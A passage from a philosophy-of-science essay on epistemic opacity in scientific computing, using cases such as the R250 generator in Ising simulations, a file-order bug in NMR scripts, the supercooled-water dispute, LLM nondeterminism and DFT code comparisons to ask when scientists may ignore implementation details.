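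In practice, the climate scientist may have to accept results that don't match exactly. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, report that exact agreement is often unattainable, partly because climate models are chaotic, so small differences grow. When developers don't expect a change of computer to alter the scientific conclusions, they can instead test whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones. They measure the model's ordinary variation by running a trusted version many times, changing the initial temperatures by amounts on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. By this standard, the scientist can again ignore the order of the additions if its effects can't be distinguished from that variation.

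New hardware can also change which details a scientist needs to know, even when her question stays the same. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes an ocean and sea-ice model whose standard configuration reproduces a stored result bit for bit on a single device. On several graphics processors, runs agree only to within rounding, because the total depends on the order in which the processors' results are combined. Suppose a developer edits the code and wants to know whether the edit changed the results. On one device, any difference from the stored result is evidence that it did, but on several she also has to know how large rounding differences can be.

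Knowledge can also go out of date. If an analyst knows that the library adds in pairs, but an update changes the method without her noticing, she no longer knows how it adds. The routine becomes an epistemic black box for her even though she hasn't forgotten anything.

### What a scientist uses and what she ought to use

If Kaiser and colleagues' epistemic perspective is read descriptively, as whatever information a scientist happens to use, then she could make any tool harmless by losing interest in it. Beisbart raises the same problem for Humphreys's definition. If an element counts as relevant only when it is relevant *to the person*, many processes will not be opaque to her because she doesn't care about them. But a climate scientist's forecasts will contain the same errors whether or not she asks how accurate her factorials are.

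Scientists sometimes ignore details on purpose. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention what the philosopher Helen Meskhidze calls the "method of ignoration", in which cosmologists treat a model as a black box to ignore details they think don't matter for their purpose. This is sensible if the details don't matter, but the cosmologists could be wrong about that.

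On a normative reading, the perspective contains the information that a scientist *ought* to use. Her indifference to that information then no longer makes a tool harmless, but we need a standard for deciding what she ought to use.

One possible standard is the practice of her discipline. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes the human perspective in science to consist of a discipline's norms, background knowledge, questions and goals. A single careless scientist can't change these, but a whole discipline can overlook something. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors, previously unknown to cosmologists, in how the packages computed integrals. If the discipline's practice determined relevance, the errors would have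 become relevant only when somebody found them. It is more natural to say that they had been relevant all along, because cosmologists wanted accurate results. In that case the standard is accuracy, and the discipline's practice is only a fallible guide to it.

Beisbart's own proposal ties relevance to the primary goal of a simulation rather than to what individuals care about. That goal is to find out how a model develops from given starting conditions. A simulation is then opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just built and run it would find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. In one of Beisbart's examples, the British climate model HadCM3 predicts a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand this outcome, scientists would need to be able to infer how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, and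 they can rarely do so without running the model again.

This standard doesn't depend on anyone's whims, but it addresses a different problem, which is how to understand a simulation. Beisbart deliberately sets aside the use of simulations to understand the world. The 0.44 metres could be very hard to explain in Beisbart's sense even if none of the choices left open by the model's specification mattered to a coastal planner.

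The irrelevance condition, which says when a scientist can ignore a choice between implementations, does better here. Under this condition, a hidden fact is relevant if varying it, while the tool still meets its specification, could change the answer by the tolerable error or more. The scientist's curiosity about the fact doesn't affect its relevance. The condition also gives the right result for the analyst, who asks how fast errors can grow, because the answer is different for adding numbers one after another than for adding them in pairs.

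To decide which computational details can be left unknown, a scientist has to consider the whole implementation rather than one detail at a time. Suppose a rainfall model uses 100 routines, and replacing any one of them could change the forecast by up to 0.02 millimetres. If the scientist can tolerate an error of one millimetre, each choice looks irrelevant on its own, but together they could change the forecast by up to two millimetres.

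This helps with a dilemma that Beisbart poses for Humphreys. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the solution of the equations for one moment in time, they are few enough for a scientist to know their results. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation doesn't seem opaque. But a million additions can matter together even if no single one does, so the scientist may need to know something about the whole set, such as a limit on its total error.

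The condition doesn't cover faulty tools, because it compares only correct implementations. CLASS and CAMB contained errors, and a scientist who knew that all correct packages agreed would still have needed to know whether hers was correct. For every question that relies on a tool's output, R must therefore include the fact that the tool meets its specification. The scientist also needs some evidence of this, which can come from outside the tool. *Beyond transparency* (2025), for instance, defends computational reliabilism, the view that a process that reliably gives trustworthy results can justify belief in them.

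The condition also does not determine how much error is tolerable, so a scientist could make every hidden detail irrelevant by tolerating enormous errors. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a greater risk of harm from a mistaken conclusion calls for more transparency, even if the researchers' interests stay the same. On this view, an engineer who uses a rainfall forecast to decide a dam's height should tolerate less error than a student who uses it in a class exercise, and may need to know more about the software.

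The scientist also chooses her question, but she can't freely change it after she announces a result. If she reports a figure for future rainfall, any hidden fact that could change the figure by more than her stated error is relevant, even if she hasn't thought about it. She can make such a fact irrelevant only by claiming less. The irrelevance condition is therefore a workable standard once the claim and the tolerable error are settled, but she doesn't settle either by being indifferent to how the tool works.

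### Knowledge spread over a team

The Community Earth System Model has about 1.5 million lines of code. Someone reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about six years to finish, and the developers would have changed many of the lines by then. A single scientist is unlikely to know every relevant fact about such a model, but a team might collectively know them all.

Humphreys compares opacity with cases where a group divides scientific or mathematical work so that nobody understands all of it, but he thinks the opacity of computational science has very different sources. A climate model involves both problems. The members of a large team can divide the code among themselves, but even together they can't follow every arithmetic operation in a simulation of a century.

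We could let K in the sketch be everything that at least one member of the team knows. This fits how scientists work. Sullivan notes that engineers build systems in modules so that people can work on different levels without knowing how each other's parts are implemented. Ratti similarly requires only that "one or more scientists" be able to trace how a tool works.

But pooling knowledge in this way overstates what a team knows. Suppose the climate scientist knows that one of her results is sensitive to tiny changes in an average, and the analyst knows that last month's update changed how the library adds. Together, these facts mean that somebody should recheck the result, but if the two never discuss it, nobody will realize this, even though the team "knows" everything it needs. Creel's example of the Python integration function has the same structure. Its developers know how it treats different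 kinds of data, and the programmer knows what data she has, but the error arises because neither knows what the other knows.

*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how hard it can be to bring such knowledge together. The Community Earth System Model had given statistically different results on two large supercomputers. The standard test could detect the difference but not its cause. Finding the cause took several months and the combined expertise of many scientists and engineers, who drew on data analysis, climate science, experience with the code and intuition. Even if they had all the necessary facts between them at the start, the model was an epistemic black box for anyone who asked why the results differed.

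Milroy and colleagues then automated much of the search. Their method first discards code that the model doesn't use or hasn't yet run by an early point in the simulation, which in their experiments reduced 1.5 million lines to about 660,000. It then maps how the remaining variables depend on one another and looks for the source of the discrepancy among those that feed into the affected outputs. In trials, the method located several kinds of cause, including sensitivity to the processor's instructions. It shortens the time a team needs to discover such hidden facts.

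A stricter test for a team is whether the person who has to answer the question knows the relevant facts or can get them from a colleague in time and in a form she can use. The form matters because, as Beisbart reports, the philosopher Cyrille Imbert identifies a separate source of opacity in simulations run by experts from several fields, none of whom has enough training to understand the whole. A climate scientist might not understand the analyst's account of how the library adds numbers, but she can use the conclusion that no sensible order of addition would change her average temperature by more than a ten-millionth of a degree. She then relies on the analyst as well as the library, and if the analyst leaves, there may be nobody to tell her whether that limit still holds after the next update.

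## Hidden details that changed scientific results

Scientists have several times reached wrong or unrepeatable results because of a computational detail they had left to their software. Four cases from physics, chemistry and machine learning show how this happens. Nobody can estimate from them how common such errors are, because in each case somebody had a second result to compare with the first, and errors can go unnoticed without one.

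### Random numbers in a model of a magnet

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of "spins", each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. To estimate the average energy at a given temperature, physicists use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program generates many random arrangements, with the probabilities that the temperature requires, and averages their energies. The Wolff algorithm does this quickly by flipping whole clusters of spins. It starts a cluster from one spin and adds each neighbour that points the same way with probability 1 − e^(−2/T), where T is the temperature in the model's own units, then repeats this step from each added spin. At the temperature where a large two-dimensional magnet loses its magnetization, this probability is about 0.586.

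For each candidate, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and adds the spin if the number is below that probability. The algorithm requires numbers that are spread evenly over this range and independent of each other. A random number generator can only imitate this, because it is a fixed formula that calculates each number from earlier ones. The generator R250, which physicists adopted in 1981, compares the binary digits of the numbers from 103 and 250 steps back and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Mertens and Bauke (2004) observe in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators* that most practitioners trust an established generator the way everybody trusts a routine for computing sines.

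Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo simulations*, showed that the Wolff algorithm can give wrong answers with random number generators reputed to be high quality. Europhysics News (1993) reported that R250 and another new generator produced significantly wrong results, while an older type with known defects produced correct ones. A physicist who needed only 5% accuracy would not have noticed the errors. R250 seemed safe in simulations of the same model with the Metropolis algorithm, an older method that usually considers one spin at a time.

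Ferrenberg and colleagues could detect the errors because the two-dimensional Ising model has an exact solution. Standard statistical tests of the generators had not revealed a problem. Coddington then used the same model to test a larger set of popular generators in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (1993), and many that do well in standard tests failed.

Ferrenberg and colleagues suspected that the cause was correlations between the binary digits of the random numbers, but Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues (1993), in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, looked for such correlations and found none. Mertens and Bauke later argued that the simulation itself exposes the generator's weakness. A cluster stops growing only when the program runs out of candidates, so its growth usually ends with an unusually high number of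 rejections. The program rejects a candidate when the random number is high, so the numbers from that stage are too high on average. This would also happen with perfect random numbers, but it would do no harm because the next number would be independent of them. R250, however, uses those numbers to compute new ones 103 and 250 steps later.

Suppose the program should add a spin with probability one-half, so it rejects a candidate whenever the first binary digit of the random number is 1. Suppose also that two earlier numbers each have an independent 60% chance of starting with 1. R250 makes the new number start with 1 only if the two earlier digits differ, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The program then adds 52% of candidates instead of 50%, so the clusters are too large.

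Mertens and Bauke also measured how uncertain the next choice is for someone who knows the earlier choices but not the exact numbers behind them. For two equally likely options, the ideal is one bit. R250's rule gives zero, because the first digits of the two earlier numbers determine the first digit of the new one. Using numbers from further back leaves the uncertainty at zero, although a test that examines only a limited stretch of numbers can then miss the problem.

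Mertens and Bauke simulated a small three-dimensional magnet using a random number generator that produces each new number by adding two earlier ones. Multiplying each sum by 3 made the simulation's errors much smaller, and multiplying it by 5 nearly eliminated them.

### File order in chemical calculations

Chemists often identify a new compound by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures each atom's "chemical shift", a number in parts per million that depends on the atom's surroundings. They calculate the shifts for each candidate structure and compare them with the measured ones. A flexible molecule can take several shapes, so the calculation must average the shifts over those shapes, giving more weight to lower-energy shapes because they are more common.

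In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Thomas Hoye and a colleague published a set of Python scripts that do this averaging. The scripts read the energies and the shifts from separate files and matched them by their positions in a list. But the Python function that lists the files doesn't guarantee any particular order, and the order can differ between operating systems. If the two kinds of file were listed in different orders, the scripts applied one shape's weight to another shape's shift.

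Suppose 80% of the molecules have a shape in which a certain carbon atom has a chemical shift of 170 parts per million (ppm), and 20% have a shape in which its shift is 180 ppm. The correct average is 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 180 = 172 ppm, but if the script swaps the weights, it returns 178 ppm. A difference of 6 ppm could easily make a chemist reject the right structure. The size of the error depends on the molecule, and there would be no error if the two shapes were equally common or had the same shift. The script gives no error message, and 178 ppm looks like an ordinary chemical shift.

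In 2019, while working out the structures of compounds from a cyanobacterium, Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues discovered that their calculated shifts depended on the computer's operating system. According to ChemistryViews, they tested the scripts on Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 and two versions of macOS, and got incorrect results on Ubuntu and one of the macOS versions. They then changed the scripts to sort the files and warn the user about possible problems.

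They couldn't say which earlier papers contained errors, partly because chemists seldom state which operating system they used. That omission was reasonable as long as everyone assumed that averaging the same numbers would give the same result on any computer. The RRID Resource Information Network's registry of research tools now has a warning in its entry for *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D* that the scripts contain a bug.

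### Velocities in supercooled water

Very pure water can stay liquid far below its freezing point. Some physicists think that at low enough temperatures this supercooled water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. Experimenters have struggled to settle the question because water below about −40 °C freezes almost at once, so theorists turned to simulations. They calculated how the water's free energy varies with density, since each form would appear as a separate basin in the free energy.

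By 2011, two groups had made this calculation with the same model of water, ST2. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two liquid basins, but David Chandler and his student David Limmer at Berkeley found one. In *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011), Limmer and Chandler argued that the supposed evidence of a second liquid was evidence of ice. They suspected that the Princeton group had stopped its simulations before the ice finished forming.

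The Berkeley group used hybrid Monte Carlo. At each step, the program gives the molecules random velocities, lets them move briefly under the laws of mechanics, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement. The probability of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and exp(−(ΔK + ΔU)/kT), where ΔK and ΔU are the changes in kinetic and potential energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This rule gives correct results only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of speeds that physics predicts at that temperature. Limmer and Chandler's second paper of the same title (2013) described the velocities as "Boltzmann distributed".

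The code picked pairs of molecules at random and swapped the velocities of their atoms, according to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018). Palmer, Poole and colleagues, in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, explain that this didn't account for the rigidity of ST2 molecules, whose atoms can't move independently. When the target temperature was 300 kelvin, the molecules' movement from place to place matched a temperature of about 597 kelvin, and their rotation matched about 3 kelvin. A rigid water molecule has three independent directions of movement and three of rotation, so the two figures average to 300, and checking only the total kinetic energy would not have revealed the error.

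The error changed the number of liquids found, which was the question being studied. In a simulation of 216 molecules at 230 kelvin and high pressure, the original Berkeley code gave one liquid basin, and the same code with corrected velocities gave two. The error also explains why Chandler and Limmer had reported that the water's density settles much faster than the orientation of its molecular bonds, as one would expect if the molecules moved too energetically and hardly rotated. Their theory of why other groups had seen a second liquid relied on this claim.

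Jeremy Palmer and Debenedetti, whose review calls the controversy definitively resolved, are parties to the dispute, but their evidence goes beyond their own code. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the corrected Berkeley code agreed with two independent codes and passed three consistency checks based on statistical mechanics. The uncorrected code reproduced the results that Limmer and Chandler had published, so it is unlikely that Palmer's team introduced the error.

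The two groups argued for years before anyone outside Berkeley looked at the code. The Princeton group first asked for it in late 2013. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the issue was "not in the reliability of simulation algorithms and codes", but that the scripts were available on request. The Princeton group requested them again, appealed to the journal's editors and received a working version. Physics Today reports that Palmer took about a week to find three or four places where an error might be, and that the team then spent a few months testing them. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2018) published the finding as a formal comment on the two Berkeley papers, a year after Chandler's death.

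Limmer still defended the method, saying that nothing in principle requires a simulation to set its starting velocities in one particular way. That is true, but as Palmer and colleagues point out, drawing velocities from a different distribution also requires changing the acceptance rule, and the Berkeley code kept the standard one.

### The same prompt at temperature zero

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. Even at temperature zero, when the program always takes the token with the highest score, a researcher who sends the same prompt to the same model twice often gets different answers.

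*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, investigates why a language model can give different outputs for the same input. They found that a model's calculation of its scores usually contains no additions whose order varies between runs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such additions can occur because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and may add the results in whatever order they finish, which changes the rounding. This is a popular explanation for the differing outputs, and the one the researchers started with (Zhang, *Notes & Learnings*, 2025).

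The result can depend on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, can divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. For example, a kernel might split a long sum among several parts of the processor when the batch is small, but leave it whole when there are enough requests to keep every part busy. Both methods are correct but can round differently, as with the two loops that computed 25! in different orders.

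A difference in rounding can change which token a language model chooses if two scores are close. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits. The first token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04, and the second token's score is 10.1. If the machine starts with 10.0 and adds the small terms one at a time, each 10.04 rounds back to 10.0, and the model chooses the second token. If it adds the four small terms first, it gets 0.16, the total rounds to 10.2, and the model chooses the first token. Real kernels keep more digits, so the scores have to be much closer for this to happen. But a long answer contains many token choices, and once one token differs, the model calculates every later score from a different text.

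Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a follow-up by a company that offers AI code editing, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Horace He and colleagues attributed the variation to additions whose order changes with batch size. They tested this by writing kernels that keep the order fixed, and all the runs matched. Morph reports that making the whole process repeatable adds about 34% to computing time. The company considers variation harmless in a chat but a bug when software applies the model's edits directly to a working program.

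The variation can also affect research on the models themselves. In reinforcement learning, one program uses a model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The simplest methods assume that the model being trained is the same one that produced the answers. If the two programs round differently, they are in effect using slightly different models. In He and colleagues' experiments, this mismatch made training unstable unless they corrected for it mathematically. When they made the two programs agree exactly, training was stable without the correction.

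### Three kinds of failure

In the water dispute, the program produced a different distribution of velocities from the one specified in the paper. The NMR scripts also departed from their specification, which was to weight each shape's shift by that shape's own energy.

On the normative reading, the choice of method for drawing velocities was outside a scientist's epistemic perspective, because any correct way of drawing them from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution would have given the same number of liquids. But whether the software met its specification was inside her perspective, as it was with the cosmology packages CLASS and CAMB. Before anyone found these errors, she might have said that how a program draws velocities or reads files lay outside her perspective, but she would have wrongly assumed that this program drew velocities correctly.

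The language model case is different because no kernel made a mistake. The instruction "take the token with the highest score" doesn't specify the order in which the kernels should add the numbers that make up the score. A researcher could read every line of the code, confirm that it was correct, and still get different answers on different days. She was wrong to think the order didn't matter, because two correct implementations gave different answers to her question. She can ask for a stricter specification, as He and colleagues did with their kernels, or ask a question that doesn't depend on the exact wording of one answer, such as how often the model solves a certain type of problem.

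The language models' answers varied because their sums were rounded and the specification left the order of addition open. Rounding causes different answers only when that order can change. The kernels from He and colleagues also round their sums, but they fix the order and return the same answer every time.

The NMR case belongs to both groups because the scripts broke their specification, while the Python function met its own, which does not specify an order. The scripts therefore needed an added sorting step, and Python needed no repair. An omission at one level can become an error at the next when a programmer relies on behavior that the underlying tool does not guarantee.

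Random number generators that use a fixed formula can't produce truly independent numbers, so they meet their specification only approximately, and the user has to hope that the shortfall doesn't matter. For R250, it seemed not to matter in the Ising model with the Metropolis algorithm, but it did with the Wolff algorithm. A physicist who switched from Metropolis to Wolff to save time would have made the generator's formula relevant, even though she kept the same generator, model and question about the model's energy.

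We could instead define a good generator as one that passes the standard tests. R250 would then meet its specification, and the fault would lie in what the tests left out. Under either definition, analysts have no general limit on the errors a generator can cause, though they can often calculate one for rounding errors. Europhysics News noted in 1993 that nobody had proved any generator random enough for any calculation, and that confidence rested mainly on the absence of counterexamples.

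Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* reports that Ferrenberg and colleagues therefore recommended testing each algorithm together with the generator it will use, even if the generator has passed other tests. Even that may not be enough if the problem size changes. Physicists later ran a three-dimensional Ising model with another cluster algorithm and a generator of the older type that had done well in 1992. One of their measurements was accurate to within 0.04% on grids from 24 to 96 spins wide. It was 3% too low at a width of 128, accurate to about 0.2% at 192, and 21% too high at 256.

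## Checking a tool without opening it

Few simulations have an exact solution like the one that exposed R250's errors. Without one, scientists often compare the outputs of several programs that different people wrote for the same calculation. If the outputs agree, the scientists feel entitled to ignore how each program works, but how justified they are depends on why the programs agree.

### Codes that agree

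Density functional theory calculates the properties of molecules and solids from the density of their electrons, which is far simpler than a full quantum description of every electron. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody fully knows one part of the energy, so physicists choose an approximation to it, called the exchange-correlation functional. That choice completely specifies the equations, so two programs that make the same choice can differ only in how they solve them.

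Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 of these programs. The team of 69 developers and expert users ran them in 40 variants on 71 crystals, each made of a single element, with the same functional throughout. For each crystal, a program calculates how the energy changes as the crystal shrinks or expands. The lowest point of that curve gives the crystal's natural volume, V₀, and the curvature there gives its stiffness. To compare programs a and b, the team lined up the lowest points of their curves and calculated the root-mean-square gap between them over volumes within 6% of V₀:

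Δ(a, b) = √( ∫ [E_b(V) − E_a(V)]² dV / 0.12V₀ ), with V running from 0.94V₀ to 1.06V₀

The average Δ over the 71 crystals was at most 1.0 millielectronvolt (meV) per atom between any two programs that treat all the electrons explicitly. This corresponds to an average volume difference of 0.38%.

To judge whether that is small, the team compared different high-quality measurements of copper, silver and gold in the same way. The measurements differed by 1.0 meV per atom, and the all-electron programs differed by 0.8 meV per atom for the same metals. In this small sample, the choice of program mattered slightly less than the choice of published measurement. Lejaeghere and colleagues treat programs that differ by 1 or even 2 meV per atom as equivalent for practical purposes.

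This is nearly a direct test of the irrelevance condition, because Δ measures the effect of swapping one program for another, and a scientist can calculate it without reading any code. But the condition also covers correct programs that nobody has written, which the comparison leaves out.

The programs once agreed less closely. Published values for the size of silicon's repeating unit used to vary by 0.05 ångströms, about as much as they differed from experiment, but the recent programs agreed to within 0.01. Many programs save time by replacing an atom's inner electrons with a simplified force on the outer ones, called a pseudopotential. The program CASTEP differed from the all-electron programs by 6.5 meV per atom with its 1998 pseudopotentials and by 0.7 with its 2015 ones. A physicist who needed a precision of 2 meV could therefore ignore the details only if using the newer set.

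In a separate test on osmium, the team gave four programs settings as close to identical as possible. Three agreed to within 0.04 meV per atom, but the fourth differed from them by about 0.2 meV per atom. The team attributed this partly to how the fourth program handles relativity's effect on the electrons' mass. Comparing the outputs revealed the difference, but explaining it required knowing how the program worked.

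In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (2023), Bosoni, Beal and colleagues extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten for each of the first 96 elements. They used new measures because Δ gives larger values for stiffer materials even when the curves look equally far apart. By these measures, they rated the agreement between two all-electron programs as excellent for 883 crystals and worse than good for only four. Results from nine pseudopotential approaches varied more, and developers used the discrepancies to improve several sets of pseudopotentials.

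The two all-electron programs use the same general method to represent the electrons, so a flaw in that method could affect both. Their agreement also holds only for the question the team tested. A chemist might want to compare the calculated lowest energies of an element's oxides to find out which is most stable. Bosoni and colleagues warn that this comparison can be wrong by as much as 1 electronvolt per atom, because they kept the settings consistent across different volumes of one material but not always between materials. An error of that size would be 1,000 times the largest average gap between the all-electron programs in the 2016 study.

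### Codes that drift apart

Programs that implement the same published algorithms can still give different results. Seismic data processing turns recordings of sound waves reflected from underground rock into pictures of the rock layers. According to Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), companies had independently developed about 15 large commercial packages for this work. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, gave nine of them the same data and settings. The difference between their outputs grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

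The differences were also not random, so a geologist could not count on averaging the outputs of several packages to cancel them. Carelessness does not obviously explain them, because Hatton and Roberts considered the industry's quality standards better than average, and its companies had large sets of test data.

The history of density functional theory suggests another explanation. Lejaeghere and colleagues say that the common programs did not yet agree five to ten years before their study. Developers had since improved their pseudopotentials, some by using Δ itself. The seismic companies were rivals who kept their code confidential, so they had less opportunity to find and remove their differences. A scientist whose package uses the standard algorithm therefore can't infer that another package would give her the same result unless somebody has compared the two.

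### Programs that fail together

Programs can also agree because they contain the same mistake. In N-version programming, which engineers proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that independent programs are expected to contain different mistakes, so when one fails, the others should outvote it.

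In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test inputs. The programs were individually extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

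Two programs can fail on the same input more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. But they both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times as often.

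More generally, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If the programmers work separately, the probability that two programs both fail on a randomly chosen input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what independent failures would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

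In the example, comparing two programs is still worthwhile because a single program fails on one input in 1,000, while both fail on only one in 10,000. When both fail, they might give different wrong answers, which would alert the user. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Their result shows that a user who multiplies the programs' failure rates together will be overconfident, but not that extra versions are useless.

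Testing can't always show how overconfident a scientist is in assuming that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail. If two programs are expected to fail together only once in a billion hours, for instance, an engineer would wait about 114,000 years on average to see it happen.

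Scientific programs often have more in common than trouble with the same hard inputs. Twenty laboratories that ran the faulty NMR scripts on the same operating system might all have got the same wrong chemical shift. Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models have made them easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share the mistakes it tends to make, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than agreement between programs written by different people.

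### When the data allow many answers

Black hole imaging is a harder case, because even perfect programs can give different pictures from the same data. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world, and each pair measures one component of the picture. There are few telescopes, so most components are missing, and many very different pictures fit the data.

Suppose a picture has only two points and the data show only that their total brightness is 10. An algorithm that selects the smoothest picture makes each point 5. One that selects the picture with the fewest bright points makes one point 10 and the other 0. Both pictures fit the data exactly, and neither algorithm has a bug. In density functional theory, the equations determine the answer and the programs approximate it, but here the algorithm has to supply part of the answer. "Find a picture that fits the data" is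 therefore an incomplete specification, and choosing an algorithm also means choosing assumptions about what the black hole looks like. An astronomer who wants to know how bright each point is has to know those assumptions.

A scientist may not need to know a tool's computational details for every question. Doboszewski and Elder describe how the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration made pictures with several methods and many settings, and trusted only the features that persisted across them. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, the ring persisted but the positions of bright spots on it changed. The choice of method is therefore close to an implementation detail for someone asking whether there is a ring, but not for someone asking where it is brightest. The evidence for a ring was less uniform for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. The collaboration sorted those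 pictures into four groups, one of which had no ring.

The methods could still agree because they share assumptions. To guard against this, the collaboration tuned some of its algorithms on disks, crescents and double blobs as well as rings, so that they would not simply produce the expected picture. The assumption that images should be smooth is harder to avoid. According to theory, the light drops sharply at the ring's inner edge, so if every method favored gradual changes, their agreement on a soft edge would be weak evidence that the edge is soft.

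A machine-learning method called PRIMO made a picture of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the earlier one from the same 2017 observations. PRIMO fills the gaps in the data with patterns from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes. Its makers scaled the simulations with a mass estimate that came partly from the collaboration's earlier analysis, so the new picture's agreement with the earlier one isn't fully independent confirmation. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes could resolve, because nothing independent can confirm them.

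They would let astronomers rely on an opaque method that learned from a wide enough range of examples, provided the astronomers track its possible biases and have tested it where other methods have already given results. Repeated observations of the same two black holes could meet these conditions. To trust results under unexplored conditions, such as higher resolutions, astronomers would also need independent methods to agree.

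Doboszewski and Elder's example of harmless opacity is a neural network that searches Hubble Space Telescope images for asteroid trails. It learned from trails that volunteers had marked, then found 2,487 possible new ones. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. The confirmed trails are trustworthy largely because scientists rejected the others. This check doesn't show how many trails the network missed.

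An outside check may reveal a problem without locating it. A collaboration of astronomers simulated the hot gas around Sagittarius A* to work out its physical properties, and compared the simulations with 11 observational constraints. Six simulations initially passed all of them, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. They could not tell whether the simulations left out some physics, a measurement was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder find this opacity more troubling than that of machine learning, because the astronomers need to know what to fix.

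### Reliability without a view inside

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a general theory of why such outside checks can justify belief. They accept Humphreys's view that people can't follow most scientific computations step by step. If justified belief required following the steps, scientists could hardly ever justify believing a simulation. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, which holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

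They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. You can expect another good cup tomorrow if a reliable machine made today's, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. You can expect the second cup without knowing how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

| Source | What it involves |
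|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves the model's equations, and that the results match the world |
| Robustness analysis | Finding the same result in models with different structures |
| History of successes and failures | Drawing on how well similar techniques have worked before |
| Expert knowledge | Relying on specialists to judge the assumptions and recognize implausible results |

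The density functional comparisons are verification, because they test whether programs solve the chosen equations. Durán and Formanek's example of robustness is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated people within each region as mixing evenly. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it infected 5% to 10% more of the population in the second, so the timing is more trustworthy than the total. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They think climate scientists have to rely on it more, however, because climate science has too little data for thorough validation.

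A scientist who relies on a check must have reasons to trust it. Durán and Formanek point out that nobody could trust a run of Schelling's model if a faulty random number generator had produced the starting board. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, it sometimes ends with something scientists can establish separately, such as the exact solution of the Ising model. The random number generator R250 had a good record with the Metropolis algorithm, but that record was no substitute for a comparison with the exact solution.

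Durán and Formanek argue only that users don't have to follow every step of a computation to trust it. Somebody still has to know the numerical algorithms, because verification includes checking that programmers have implemented them correctly. Outside evidence that a library computes averages correctly is enough for the climate scientist, but it doesn't show the order in which the library adds, which the numerical analyst needs to know.

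### Duede's objection

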